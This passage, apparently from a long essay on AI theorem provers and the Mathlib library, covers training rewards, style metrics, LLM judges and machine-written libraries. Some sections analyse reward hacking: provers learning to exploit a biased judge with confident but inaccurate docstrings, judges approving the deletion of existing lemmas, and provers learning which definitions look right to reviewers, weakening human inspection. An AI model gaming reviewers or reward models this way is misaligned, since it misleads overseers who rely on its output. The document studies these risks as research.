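The preference for proving things afresh also appears outside Lean. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three language models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language. For each proposition, the models received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions they could cite. The researchers compared the models' citations with those in Heath's English translation.

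The similarity of two proofs is the number of sources both cite divided by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites four sources, another cites six, and they have three in common, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Proofs from separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 to each other but only about 0.37 to Heath's.

About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. For Proposition 18 of Book V, which concerns proportions, Heath argues by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. Opus's proof starts again from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs share no citations. Mathlib pull request 11640 is a similar case, because its author had missed an existing lemma.

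Some of the difference probably arises because Heath's text often uses definitions without citing them, while the models had to list everything they used. Li and colleagues classified 68% of Opus's proofs as following Heath's route with more or less detail, and 27% as taking a different route, compared with 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. But all three models still tended to cite earlier results than Heath did when the researchers counted only citations of propositions.

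Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference. This suggests that the habit isn't just a misunderstanding of the task, though training might change it. Because the study includes only one human author, Heath, it can't show how similar two mathematicians' citations would be. Li and colleagues also didn't test formal proofs, where searching the library might lead a model to results it would otherwise prove again.

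### Do the counts match reviewers' judgments?

None of these studies tested its statistics against what reviewers think of the code. *Lean Census* proposes two checks that nobody has yet carried out. When people move material from a research project into Mathlib, the material's statistics should become more like Mathlib's. If someone turned Mathlib's lemmas back into inline claims, the altered code's statistics should become less like Mathlib's. These checks would show whether the statistics respond to changes in structure, but not how much reviewers care about each change.

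The pairs of early and accepted versions in *MathlibPR* offer a more direct test. If the accepted versions usually have fewer inline claims, and comments show that reviewers asked for the change, the count would reflect a real preference.

The quality indicators that Kim Morrison and Rémy Degenne published on Tau Ceti's blog in October 2026 are closer to the faults that reviewers mention. According to *Lean Census*, some use a language model to flag unnecessary hypotheses and duplicated material in several libraries, including Mathlib, Tau Ceti and FormalFrontier. Others are counts that need no model, such as how often code unfolds a definition outside the file that introduces it. Frequent unfolding can mean that the definition lacks an adequate API.

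Counting how often proofs unfold definitions can mislead, as it would have in Ilin and Nugent's project, where the agents stopped most of the unfolding without designing a good API. In a similar count, *Lean Census* found about one explicit unfolding per hundred theorems in each of Mathlib, Tau Ceti and FormalFrontier.

An agent could improve the other counts just as easily without improving the library. It could delete the word `private` everywhere, or turn each inline claim into a separate lemma that only one proof uses. The second change would reduce the number of inline claims to zero and increase the text used once.

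The counts are least informative about definitions, where reviewers' judgment matters most. The agents' duplicate of `sheafSections` appears in a table of totals as one more definition, and counting instances or tokens doesn't show whether a concept is worth defining. At most, the averages reflect the combined effect of Mathlib's reviews, conventions and years of refactoring, and the younger libraries have had much less refactoring.

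AI companies already make claims about taste that are worth testing. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company's chief executive, Carina Hong, said that an in-house expert initially taught the agents taste and that they had since picked it up on their own. *Lean Census* left this library out because of its size. Even if the library's counts matched Mathlib's, reviewers would still need to examine a sample of its definitions and statements, preferably unlabelled and mixed with human-written ones.

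## What provers take from the library in training

If Axiom's agents did pick up some taste, it came from either instructions or training. Most theorem provers get little instruction about style, but their developers use Mathlib to train them, and the provers use it when they work. Past review decisions can therefore influence a prover even if nobody tries to teach it taste.

### From the library to the prover

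Developers use the library most directly when they train provers on its accepted code. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe doing this for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 examples from human-written Mathlib proofs, partly so that it would imitate expert tactics. Each example pairs a proof state (the current hypotheses and goals) with the tactic a contributor used there. This shows how someone took one step, but not why the theorem has those hypotheses or why it is in a particular file.

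DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned mostly from proofs that other models wrote. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked a general model, DeepSeek-V3, to split hard theorems into `have` statements, each ending in `sorry`. A smaller prover filled the gaps. They paired the completed proofs with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make a few hundred examples, then fine-tuned the new prover on these and on a larger set of machine-written proofs that Lean had verified. Any influence from Mathlib's reviewers came through the earlier models. The few hundred examples were built from inline claims by design.

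Less is known publicly about the other provers. *MathlibPR* describes Goedel-Prover-V2 as fine-tuned on Mathlib, and Kimina as trained by reinforcement learning on formal competition problems. According to Ren and colleagues, Kimina's developers first collected complete formal proofs with their informal counterparts, and had general-purpose models write the reasoning connecting them.

The library also supplies the definitions used to state training problems. AlphaProof's developers had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. Mistranslated problems were still useful for practice, so AlphaProof learned from many statements that no reviewer would accept, though they relied on definitions that reviewers had accepted, apart from a small set that the developers added. Where Mathlib lacked suitable material, as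 in olympiad geometry, the developers used a different system. They also wrote about 100 missing elementary theorems, and Mathlib has since accepted many of their additions. Similarly, Aristotle worked on lemmas for a vanishing theorem stated using only Mathlib's concepts.

A prover can also look up existing lemmas while it works. Seed-Prover's published proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad contain calls to `exact?` and `apply?`, which search the library for a lemma that fits the goal. AlphaProof's network receives the proof state and writes a tactic as text, so it can cite a lemma by name only if it learned the name in training. In both cases the prover can use only what somebody has stated separately, so a reviewer who asks a contributor to turn an inline claim into a lemma also gives provers something to cite.

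The training data of general language models may also include the review discussions, because pull request pages are public. Descriptions of that data like "code and mathematical text" are too broad to show whether it does.

### Two correct proofs under a kernel reward

After this kind of preparation, developers usually improve a prover with reinforcement learning. The prover attempts many theorems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. A kernel reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Ren and colleagues used this as their main reward, generating 32 attempts per theorem.

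To see what a kernel reward does to style, suppose that training also penalises the prover for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model writes proof $y$ for a given theorem, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Now define

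$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $R(y) = \beta \ln\big(Z\,\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Two correct proofs $y_1$ and $y_2$ both have reward 1, so the exponential factors cancel in their ratio:

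$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}.$$

If the starting model was twice as likely to write the first proof as the second, the trained model is too, because the reward doesn't change their relative likelihood.

The balance between styles can still change, because some styles fail more often. Suppose that a prover writes in an idiomatic style, with short proofs that cite library lemmas, or in an explicit style that spells out every step. The figures are invented:

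| | Idiomatic | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting model's attempts | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate | 20% | 40% |
| Correct proofs, as a share of all attempts | 16% | 8% |
| Share of the correct proofs | 67% | 33% |

With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the weight of each correct proof by $e^5$, or about 148, relative to a failed attempt. About 98% of the trained prover's attempts are then correct, and 67% of them are idiomatic. Idiomatic proofs also made up 67% of the correct proofs before training. The idiomatic share of all attempts falls from 80% to 67% because failed attempts become rare, so the fall does not show that the reward favours explicit proofs.

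The effect can be larger on hard theorems. If attempts in the idiomatic style succeed 1% of the time and attempts in the explicit style 10%, only 29% of the correct proofs are idiomatic. Developers who choose theorems that are difficult but solvable, as Ren and colleagues did, may therefore end up with a more explicit prover even though the reward does not depend on style.

### How well the model fits real training

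This is a model of training, and real training differs from it in ways that push style in different directions. One is that developers may leave out the penalty. Every prover that always succeeds then gets the maximum reward, whatever its style, and the result depends on how training gets there. Suppose there are only three possible outputs: an idiomatic proof, an explicit proof and a failure, with probabilities $p_i$, $p_e$ and $p_f$. If training gives each output its own adjustable score and follows the exact gradient of the success rate, then

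$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_e} = (p_i - p_e)\, p_f.$$

The more common correct proof makes up a growing share of the correct proofs until failures disappear. If the idiomatic proof starts at 16%, the other correct proof at 8% and failures at 76%, the idiomatic proof makes up 94% of the correct ones by the time failures are down to 1%. A real network can't adjust the probability of each proof separately, so the 94% figure is only illustrative.

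Repeated fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. In expert iteration, which Ren and colleagues also used, a prover attempts some theorems, developers retrain it on the correct proofs, and the process repeats. If the prover reproduces the mix of styles in those proofs when it attempts new theorems, and each style's success rate stays constant from round to round, the idiomatic share of correct proofs falls from 67% in the first round to 50% in the second and 33% in the third.

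Developers also sometimes reward the form of a proof directly. Ren and colleagues noticed that the prover often departed from its planned lemmas, so early in training they penalised proofs that left any of them out. They report that this made the prover more accurate, especially on complex theorems. The penalty also had the effect of rewarding inline claims, which are much more common in machine-written libraries than in Mathlib. In this case at least, the developers' choice explains part of the difference.

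AlphaProof's reward also depends on more than whether the kernel accepts a proof. It subtracts one point for each tactic, but when a proof splits into independent parts, only the longest part counts. A proof that splits into parts of 10 and 2 tactics loses 10 points after the split, while one that splits into two parts of 6 tactics loses 6. Hubert and colleagues wanted AlphaProof to divide goals into parts of similar difficulty. The reward probably encourages automation as well, because a powerful automatic tactic carries the same one-point penalty as a trivial one.

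Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs containing tactics that do nothing. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) reports that just deleting these with a linter cut the average proof length from 334 to 302 tokens on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and from 1,468 to 1,359 on PutnamBench, a set of harder university competition problems. A reward based only on the kernel's check does not penalize such tactics, but Mathlib's automatic checks flag them, so the prover is unlikely to have learned to include them from accepted code.

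A prover that writes a whole proof before Lean checks it can add extra tactics in case the first ones don't finish the proof. These extra tactics may have helped the Goedel prover succeed. One of its proofs uses 295 tokens to show that there are $n - 1$ whole numbers from 1 to $n - 1$, and ends with a long run of simplifications, case splits and arithmetic tactics.

Gu and colleagues blame the correctness-only reward for long proofs such as Seed-Prover's proof of one olympiad problem, which has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. This example shows that the reward didn't prevent long proofs, but not that it caused them, since the starting model may already have written long proofs. A better test would give the same theorems to a prover before and after reinforcement learning and compare only the correct proofs. If the model is right, the mix of styles on each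 theorem should barely change.

### Rewarding short proofs

Gu and colleagues trained a model, ProofOptimizer, to shorten other provers' work. It receives a correct proof $x$ and writes another proof $y$ of the same theorem. If $y$ is correct and no longer than $x$, the reward is the fraction of tokens saved,

$$R(x, y) = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|},$$

and otherwise it is zero. (The published formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since it would penalise every proof that got shorter.) Two correct proofs no longer have the same reward, so under a penalty like the one above their ratio would change by a factor of $e^{(R_1 - R_2)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, a proof that saves 50% of the tokens would gain a factor of 2.7 over one that saves 30%. Gu and colleagues left the penalty out, so nothing in the objective held the model to its original style.

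One version of ProofOptimizer, trained by expert iteration alone, shortened proofs over eight rounds, starting each round from the shortest proof so far. This cut miniF2F proofs by an average of 88% and PutnamBench proofs by 57%. With a single attempt per proof, the version with reinforcement learning saved more tokens on miniF2F (64% compared with 49%). With 32 attempts, it saved slightly less on miniF2F (71% compared with 72%) and less on PutnamBench (21% compared with 26%). Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, as one would expect if training without a penalty favours proofs that are already common.

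Shorter proofs were usually faster to check, but some were much slower, typically because the model had replaced a quick argument with a check of every case. When Gu and colleagues chose proofs by how much computation Lean needed rather than by length, no miniF2F proof became slower, and the proofs were only slightly longer. Many miniF2F proofs shrank to one automatic tactic. That may be ideal for a routine inequality, but a reader learns little from it about why the theorem is true.

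Proof length also leaves out most of what reviewers ask for. ProofOptimizer's measure ignores comments and the length of names. When the researchers shortened Seed-Prover's four olympiad proofs, they kept all 234 theorem statements and changed only the proofs, so the model couldn't merge two redundant lemmas or generalise a narrow one. Even so, another model scored about 2% higher on miniF2F when fine-tuned on the shortened proofs than when fine-tuned on the originals.

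Newer tools balance several measurable goals. *Lean Refactor* (2026) gives a language model annotated strategies for making proofs shorter, faster to compile or compatible with more versions of Lean, without changing the model's weights. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) searches for replacement proofs on 60 such tasks and keeps the best one that Lean verifies. Both make code easier to maintain, but their goals don't include whether a lemma is worth stating.

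### Designing lemmas instead of minimising length

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, argue that qualities such as readability and reusability are too hard to measure for a program to optimise them directly. Their system follows a procedure modelled on how people revise proofs, and involves no further training:

1. An outside model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads a working proof and suggests fragments to extract. A tool turns each into a separate theorem.
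2. The outside model proposes more general lemmas to replace the fragments, after an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 has searched Mathlib for related material.
3. The agent proves the new lemmas.
4. The agent rewrites the original proof to use them and deletes the temporary theorems.

In one example, the problem is to show that for any sequence of compact sets of rational numbers $K_0, K_1, \dots$, some compact set of rationals isn't inside any $K_n$. In the proof, each $q_n$ is a rational outside $K_n$ and within $1/(n+1)$ of 0. The points $q_n$ together with 0 form a compact set that isn't inside any $K_n$.

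The original machine-written proof took 86 lines, many of them showing from the definition that this set is compact. An ordinary Claude Code refactoring moved that argument into a lemma about rational numbers converging to 0, and ended up with 84 lines. The four-step procedure produced a more general lemma, which amounts to this:

```lean
lemma tendsto_of_dist_lt {X : Type*} [PseudoMetricSpace X] {a : X} {u : ℕ → X}
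    (hu : ∀ n, dist (u n) a < 1 / (n + 1)) : Tendsto u atTop (𝓝 a)
```

In any space with a suitable notion of distance, a sequence converges to $a$ if its $n$th point is within $1/(n+1)$ of $a$. Mathlib already had the fact that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact, so the whole proof took only 52 lines. A Mathlib reviewer might ask for an even more general statement about convergence, since any bound that tends to 0 would work in place of $1/(n+1)$.

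A language model judge scored the results on structure, lemma statements, tactics, reuse and readability. Compared with the ordinary refactoring, the average score rose from 3.96 to 4.27 on 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and from 3.75 to 4.19 on 96 from PutnamBench. The largest gains were in lemma statements. On the 12 problems, the procedure scored higher despite removing fewer words than the ordinary refactoring, so brevity alone doesn't explain the scores.

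Human reviewers agreed with the judge about which refactoring was better on 21 of 28 problems (75%). With so few problems, the true rate could be from about 57% to 87%. The judge's criteria also reward general lemma statements, which the procedure calls for, so some of the gain may come from matching those criteria.

Another of the paper's results is less favourable. In what the paper describes as a comparison with the original proofs, the full procedure won on 39.1% of problems and lost on 52.2%. Its average score was still 0.31 higher, so it must have won by larger margins than it lost by. The comparison's scores for separate qualities are identical to the PutnamBench gains over the ordinary refactoring, so it isn't clear which proofs it used. Without the outside model, the average change was −0.55, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the design advice.

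Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes rejects useful lemmas for not being general enough. Generality can also be a misleading target if a system applies it as a rule.

### Merge history as a reward

*MathlibPR* proposes training a reward model on its pairs of early and accepted versions and using it to steer provers towards code that maintainers would merge. Caldwell suggests using ProofJudge's scores as a reward. Neither project has trained a prover this way.

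Such a reward could include qualities that length misses, but it would also include the judge's mistakes. The noise in Caldwell's judges would mostly slow training, because random errors average out over many attempts. Consistent mistakes are worse. If a judge always gives 0.4 extra points, on a 0-to-1 scale, for a confident docstring, then at $\beta = 0.2$ training multiplies by 7.4 the odds of a proof with such a docstring relative to an equally good proof without one. At $\beta = 0.1$, which lets the reward change the prover more, the factor is 55. The prover would learn to write confident docstrings whether or not they were accurate.

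A judge that is reliable on human pull requests may still be unreliable on a prover's code. Both versions in each *MathlibPR* pair come from a contribution that maintainers eventually accepted. A prover in training may write things that no contributor would submit, and a reward model trained on these pairs would have no examples of how reviewers respond to them. The judges in APE-Bench accepted a solution that deleted 15 existing lemmas, and if a reward model made the same mistake, training could make such deletions more common.

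The kernel can prevent some of this. If developers gave the style reward only to correct proofs of a fixed statement, a prover couldn't gain approval by weakening the theorem. But this protection disappears when the prover also chooses the definitions and statements.

### Form, approval and purpose

A prover trained on past review decisions could learn to imitate the form of accepted code or to predict what reviewers will approve. It could also learn to pursue the goals behind their approval, such as making the next person's proof easier.

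Provers can learn different things from the library and so write different code. For example, contributors once gave `simp` explicit lists of lemmas for speed, a practice the style guide now discourages. A prover that imitates form might add a list because many older proofs have one. A prover that predicts approval would leave it out if it expected a reviewer to object. A prover that pursues the reviewers' goals would time the proof and consider how likely the list is to break, even if nobody was going to review the code.

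There is good evidence that provers imitate the library. AlphaProof was fine-tuned to imitate Mathlib's tactics and could already solve some problems before reinforcement learning began. But the useless tactics that Goedel-Prover writes show that the imitation is selective.

The evidence that models can predict review decisions comes from general language models. ProofJudge's models beat chance, but they had written criteria and could search the library, so the result doesn't show that they had learned reviewers' preferences in training. The specialised provers in *MathlibPR* did no better than chance when given the fullest evidence. When Goedel was uncertain about a version, its responses raised concerns about the proof's readability 50% of the time, compared with 28% for DeepSeek and 17% for Qwen. *MathlibPR* suggests that Goedel has learned more about Mathlib's proof style than the other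 two, but if so, this didn't help it identify the accepted version.

No study has shown that a prover pursues the goals behind reviewers' approval. The agents in Ilin and Nugent's project removed the unnecessary hypothesis that a reviewer named, but missed similar ones. Hubert and colleagues call teaching AI systems mathematical taste an open research question. One could test whether a prover has such goals by giving it a series of related theorems and rewarding it only for proving the current one. Imitation would be a less likely explanation if the prover regularly stated lemmas that helped with later theorems, even when this put it at a disadvantage and Mathlib's usual style wouldn't suggest it.

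### The case for systems that don't model people

Some AI safety researchers would prefer provers to know less about reviewers. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on advanced AI systems that don't model people. Most proposals for making advanced AI safe have it learn what people want, for example from their approval or observed behaviour. A system trained on approval learns about what people approve of with limited time and information, which Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish from what those people would want on reflection.

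Their main example is a system that designs public transport for a city. If the system has information about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to experts probably is good. If it also has information about what experts like to see, the design may look good partly because the system tailored it to their tastes. The experts' inspection is then a weaker check, much as an exam is a weaker test of students who have practised on past papers.

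They also worry about bugs. A programming error that reverses the sign of an objective seems less dangerous if the objective is about puzzles than if it is about human preferences. ProofOptimizer's published formula has a reversed sign, which shows how easily this can happen, although the worst result there would have been longer proofs. A system that models people accurately is also closer to being able to manipulate them.

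Kumar and Garrabrant mention theorem proving as a task that doesn't depend on people, and a kernel reward fits that description well. A prover could exploit the kernel only through a bug in Lean, but reviewers have preferences that it could exploit. They judge a definition by reading it and its API, so a prover trained on their approval could learn to write definitions that look right. Commelin and Topaz recommend lemmas as evidence for a definition, but that evidence would be weaker if the prover had learned which lemmas reassure people.

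Avoiding human models has drawbacks, which Kumar and Garrabrant discuss. A useful task is hard to specify without knowing what people want, and a system without that knowledge may perform worse. A prover that knew nothing about reviewers would probably keep producing code that Mathlib can't use. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them, and they don't claim that their arguments are decisive.

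The taste recorded in Mathlib would add little to what most current provers have already learned about people. AlphaProof was trained on far more text before its Mathlib examples, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from a general language model. For a prover trained only on formal mathematics, the library could be the main source of information about people. Its definitions would show which concepts mathematicians find worth naming, and its docstrings would contain explanations in English. Merge labels alone carry very little information, but review comments contain the information that would most weaken an inspection: what reviewers notice, what persuades them and, by omission, what they overlook.

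### An experiment on library taste

One could test this by training four small provers from scratch, with no human text except what the table lists:

| Prover | Material from Mathlib |
|---|---|
| A | Definitions and statements, with random names and no docstrings |
| B | The same, plus Mathlib's proofs with the same random names |
| C | Mathlib as published |
| D | Mathlib as published, plus early versions and review comments |

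All four provers would get the same amount of training and the same kernel reward, with machine-found proofs making up the difference in text. The researchers would then freeze each prover and train a small predictor on its internal representations, using the same few labelled examples each time. One task would be to predict which of two versions of a new pull request the maintainers accepted, and another would be to predict which of two faulty definitions an expert is more likely to miss. Training the predictor on an untrained network would show how much it learns from the labelled examples alone.

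If B did better than A on the first task but not on the second, B would have learned something about mathematicians' preferences from Mathlib's proofs without becoming better at fooling them. If D did much better than C at predicting missed faults, developers who want independent human review would have a reason to keep review comments out of training.

Prover A wouldn't be free of human influence, because its definitions would still reflect reviewers' choices, such as the third version of the fraction field. If machines invented the definitions instead, the provers would no longer be working on the same theorems. The experiment would also have to use much smaller models than AlphaProof, whose main training phase took about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's specialised chips. Smaller models might fail to learn things about reviewers that a large one would.

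## Libraries with other admission rules

Provers can pick up reviewers' preferences from Mathlib because people read its code before accepting it. Other libraries of formal proofs have different admission rules, and some don't require anyone to read the code. Comparing them with Mathlib helps show which parts of its standard are necessary for a library to work and which are only reviewers' preferences.

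### Referees, automatic tests and model reviews

The Archive of Formal Proofs, which collects work for the proof assistant Isabelle, is older than Mathlib and resembles a journal. Authors submit a whole development under their own names, referees assess it, and editors decide whether to publish it. The archive also maintains what it accepts, as *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) mentions. It publishes a dated entry for each accepted development, but not the exchanges that led to acceptance. Entries don't have to share definitions, so the same concept can appear in many slightly different forms.

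Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin designed merely-true, a library for AI-written mathematics, in late 2025 but, according to Morrison, had not launched it by February 2026. Under the rules that thequantummilkman reproduces, a person would approve each contributor's account, and automatic tests would decide everything else. The library would accept any Lean file that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms. Contributors could rewrite or delete each other's code. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled, and anyone who wanted a file back could repair and restore it.

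A merge into merely-true would show only that a proof is correct. Floris van Doorn liked the deletion rule because the proofs that survived it might reveal which kinds of machine-written proof are robust. The rule would also be severe. Ilin reports how many projects broke in each of six Lean updates in Lean Pool, an archive that repairs broken projects instead of deleting them. The mildest update broke 3 of 148 projects and the worst broke 44 of 59.

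Lean Pool sits between Mathlib and merely-true, in the description given by Lean Pool's *lean-pool*, the project's front page. It collects finished formalisations of known, named results, whether people or AI systems wrote them. Each project needs a card that gives its authors, its source, the origin of its proofs and its main results in ordinary words. Linters check the code, a language model reviews whether the statements are faithful and significant, and maintainers oversee the merges. (Ilin discloses that AI wrote all but about a page of the paper, so its interpretations deserve some caution.)

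The model's reviews left 296 reports, most of them approvals. The two verdicts agreed in 37 of 69 pairs of reports on the same pull request. No pair covers exactly the same version, and the code or the reviewing model may have changed between reports, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how noisy the reviewer is. Nobody has independently checked whether the verdicts were right. The early reviews cost a median of 20 cents. A redesigned service that read large contributions in portions came to $89 at list prices over only six reviews. The maintainers had switched it off by 21 September 2026.

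PhyslibAlpha takes contributions in physics after a lighter review than PhysLib's, so acceptance there is weaker evidence of what physicists want from a library.

| Library | Who decides | What a contribution needs | What the decision leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Referees and editors | A development worth publishing | A dated entry |
| merely-true (as designed) | Automatic tests | A complete proof from an approved account | The file, until an update breaks it |
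| Lean Pool | Tests, a language model, maintainers | A complete proof of a named result | A project card, often a model's report |
| Tau Ceti | Language models following written rubrics | A place in a human-written roadmap, and quality | Verdicts and comments under each rubric |
| Mathlib | Reviewers and maintainers | General, usable, maintainable mathematics | A public discussion and successive versions |

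Lean Pool's rules favour finished results that people can look up, while Mathlib's reviewers look for parts that other people can build with. Mathlib's maintainers merged the small lemma, discussed earlier, that Grönwall's bound never decreases. Lean Pool would presumably refuse it, since its maintainers have removed one project for being too small and another for covering textbook material. Lean Pool does include the agents' proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, although an expert found only one of its 62 definitions good.

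### The "sloplib" debate

Buzzard started the "sloplib" thread on 4 February 2026 by describing slow progress on a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs a lot of theory about elliptic curves. AI systems were using Lean to solve problems posed by Erdős, but they couldn't attempt problems in the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, because Mathlib didn't have the definitions to state them. Buzzard guessed that about a thousand definitions were missing across mathematics. Mathlib's contributors would need at least several years to supply them, and AI systems held to lower standards might need months.

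Buzzard proposed a thought experiment in which someone copies Mathlib and lets AI systems add to it and maintain it, with proofs ten times too long and definitions that have no API. He asked how the library would collapse, if it did, assuming the money didn't run out.

Anne Baanen's answer was the cost of compiling it. Mathlib already had ten machines for its automatic builds, and huge machine-written files would need many more. Bryan Wang added that mathematicians might no longer be able to run such a library on their own computers. Seven months later, Ilin built three libraries on one machine:

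| | Million lines | Build time, minutes | Processor hours per million lines | Peak memory, GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.33 | 37 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Lean Pool | 3.23 | 60 | 4.4 | 20.0 |
| Tau Ceti | 1.46 | 31 | 4.9 | 10.7 |

Each figure comes from a single build, but the difference per line is modest. Both newer libraries differ somewhat from the one Buzzard imagined, because they ban the option that lets authors raise Lean's resource limits, and Lean Pool's agents regularly look for slow proofs. Each theorem could still take much more computation if machine-written proofs use more lines for the same mathematics. The memory figures are more worrying in light of Wang's objection.

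Joseph Myers argued that waste would multiply. If each proof is ten times too long and rests on ten times too many lemmas, each of which appears in ten variants, then a development $n$ levels deep needs $10^n$ times as much code. But by the medians in *Lean Census*, machine-written proofs are less than five times as long as human-written ones. Proof length doesn't measure the duplication of theories, however, and Lean Pool's rules allow such duplication. Its September catalogue lists two projects on Euler's pentagonal number theorem, one of which contains two independent proofs.

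Several people thought the definitions would fail first. Rémy Degenne pointed out that AI systems were proving theorems about objects that Mathlib's contributors had carefully defined, and wondered how much of that ability would remain when a theorem rested on several sloppy definitions. Michael Rothgang said that finding the right definitions is the hardest part of formalising differential geometry. Alex Meiburg expected models that read poor definitions to write more of them, until whole areas of the library were useless.

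Buzzard then turned to the definition of a connected reductive group, which the Langlands program needs. The first choice is whether to represent such a group as a scheme (a geometric object) or a Hopf algebra (an algebraic one). Both are legitimate, and the choice affects everything built on it. Brian Conrad, an expert, warned that one tempting definition is wrong over some fields. When Buzzard asked a cheap version of Claude for a definition, it left out the condition that makes a group reductive. People also struggle to write such definitions. Buzzard recalled that schemes and group cohomology each took three attempts to get right in Lean.

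Alex Kontorovich relayed Christian Szegedy's more optimistic argument that mathematics is robust. Mathematicians often get a definition wrong, run into trouble using it, and change it, so AI systems could presumably do the same. Srinivas, a computer scientist in the thread, replied that formal code is brittle even if mathematics is robust. Kontorovich also imagined separate agents that would shorten proofs, find abstractions and bring code up to Mathlib's conventions. AINTLIB, a number theory library, now works somewhat like this. One Claude agent writes tickets, and others clean up code, generalise it or split long proofs. Its projects include HasseWeil and NagellLutz, which share their names with theorems about elliptic curves.

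Filippo Nuccio worried that people would lose a skill nobody has fully written down. Mathlib's contributors learned to design a formal library by struggling to meet its standard, and if newcomers stopped doing that, the knowledge would be very hard to rebuild. Srinivas similarly argued that people can repair a bad definition close to an area they have worked in, but can help less the further a machine-written theory goes beyond that area. Patrick Massot thought the discussion of feasibility missed the point, because people do pure mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it together, an objection that becomes stronger as models become more capable.

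Terence Tao offered the Equational Theories Project as an existing case where producing new theorems didn't require a high bar for admission. The project settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another, among more than 4,000 laws. Contributors formalised about 600,000 of the answers in Lean, and the rest follow from these. Automatic tools produced nearly all the proofs, and few of these proofs give a human reader any insight. But the project needed hardly any new definitions, so it doesn't test Degenne's concern.

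Lean Pool is a second case. Ilin reports that its maintainer has used the machine-written vanishing theorem in another project. The poor definitions inside it did no harm there, presumably because the theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. A later project that needed the agents' own definitions would have a much harder time. So a library can probably accept a poor proof that nobody will read, provided that it holds every definition in the theorem's statement to a high standard. Martin Dvořák suggested something close to this in the thread. He proposed banning public definitions from the new library and letting AI systems add only theorems about Mathlib's concepts. As Jireh Loreaux replied, that wouldn't get very far, and it wouldn't supply Buzzard's thousand definitions.

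The large machine-written proofs of summer 2026 weaken the prediction of collapse, because models completed them by building on long chains of their own work. But each was written to prove a particular result, so they don't show that people, or other models, could build a second theory on the same code.

### Mathlib's share of the code

Srinivas also objected that a low-standard library would grow faster than Mathlib, so future models would train mainly on it. An Isabelle user had told Srinivas that models sometimes write Lean code when asked for Isabelle, because their training data contains much more Lean.

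The growth has happened. On 21 September 2026, by Ilin's count, Mathlib had 2.33 million of the 7.02 million lines in the three libraries above, or 33%. Later counts give 2.4 million lines for Mathlib, 6.5 million for Tau Ceti and, on Lean Pool's front page, 14.9 million for Lean Pool, which puts Mathlib's share at 10%. People wrote some of the code outside Mathlib. Of Lean Pool's 211 projects in September, 70 were written by people, 102 by AI systems, and 39 by both. But the largest project, on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, was AI-written and made up a fifth of the archive.

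Michal Buran replied to Srinivas that developers can curate their training data. To give Mathlib the same weight as the other two libraries together, they would have to repeat it about nine times. Alternatively, they could fine-tune on Mathlib alone at the end, as AlphaProof's developers did with Mathlib's proofs. Lean Pool's cards make some filtering easy because they label each project's proofs as human, AI or mixed. Code elsewhere on GitHub often has no such label, and even a reliable label wouldn't show whether a proof was any good.

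Gu and colleagues got a small gain from fine-tuning on shortened proofs, which is some evidence that the mix matters. The mix could affect style more than success, because a prover trained mostly on long, explicit proofs gets no extra kernel reward for writing shorter ones. Matthew Ballard pointed to a more immediate problem, which is that long proofs fill up the limited text an agent can consider while it works. Curating the training data doesn't help with that if the agent has to use the library.

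### How Tau Ceti reviews code

Tau Ceti is the most ambitious attempt so far to keep high standards without human reviewers. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative support it with academic and industrial partners. People write the roadmaps and the review rubrics, and AI systems write and review the code. As Tau Ceti describes the process, a contribution goes through these steps:

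1. People draft a roadmap for an area of mathematics, and other people review it.
2. A contributor runs an AI agent, which looks for maintenance and reviewing to do before it starts new mathematics. If it does start, it writes the code and opens a pull request.
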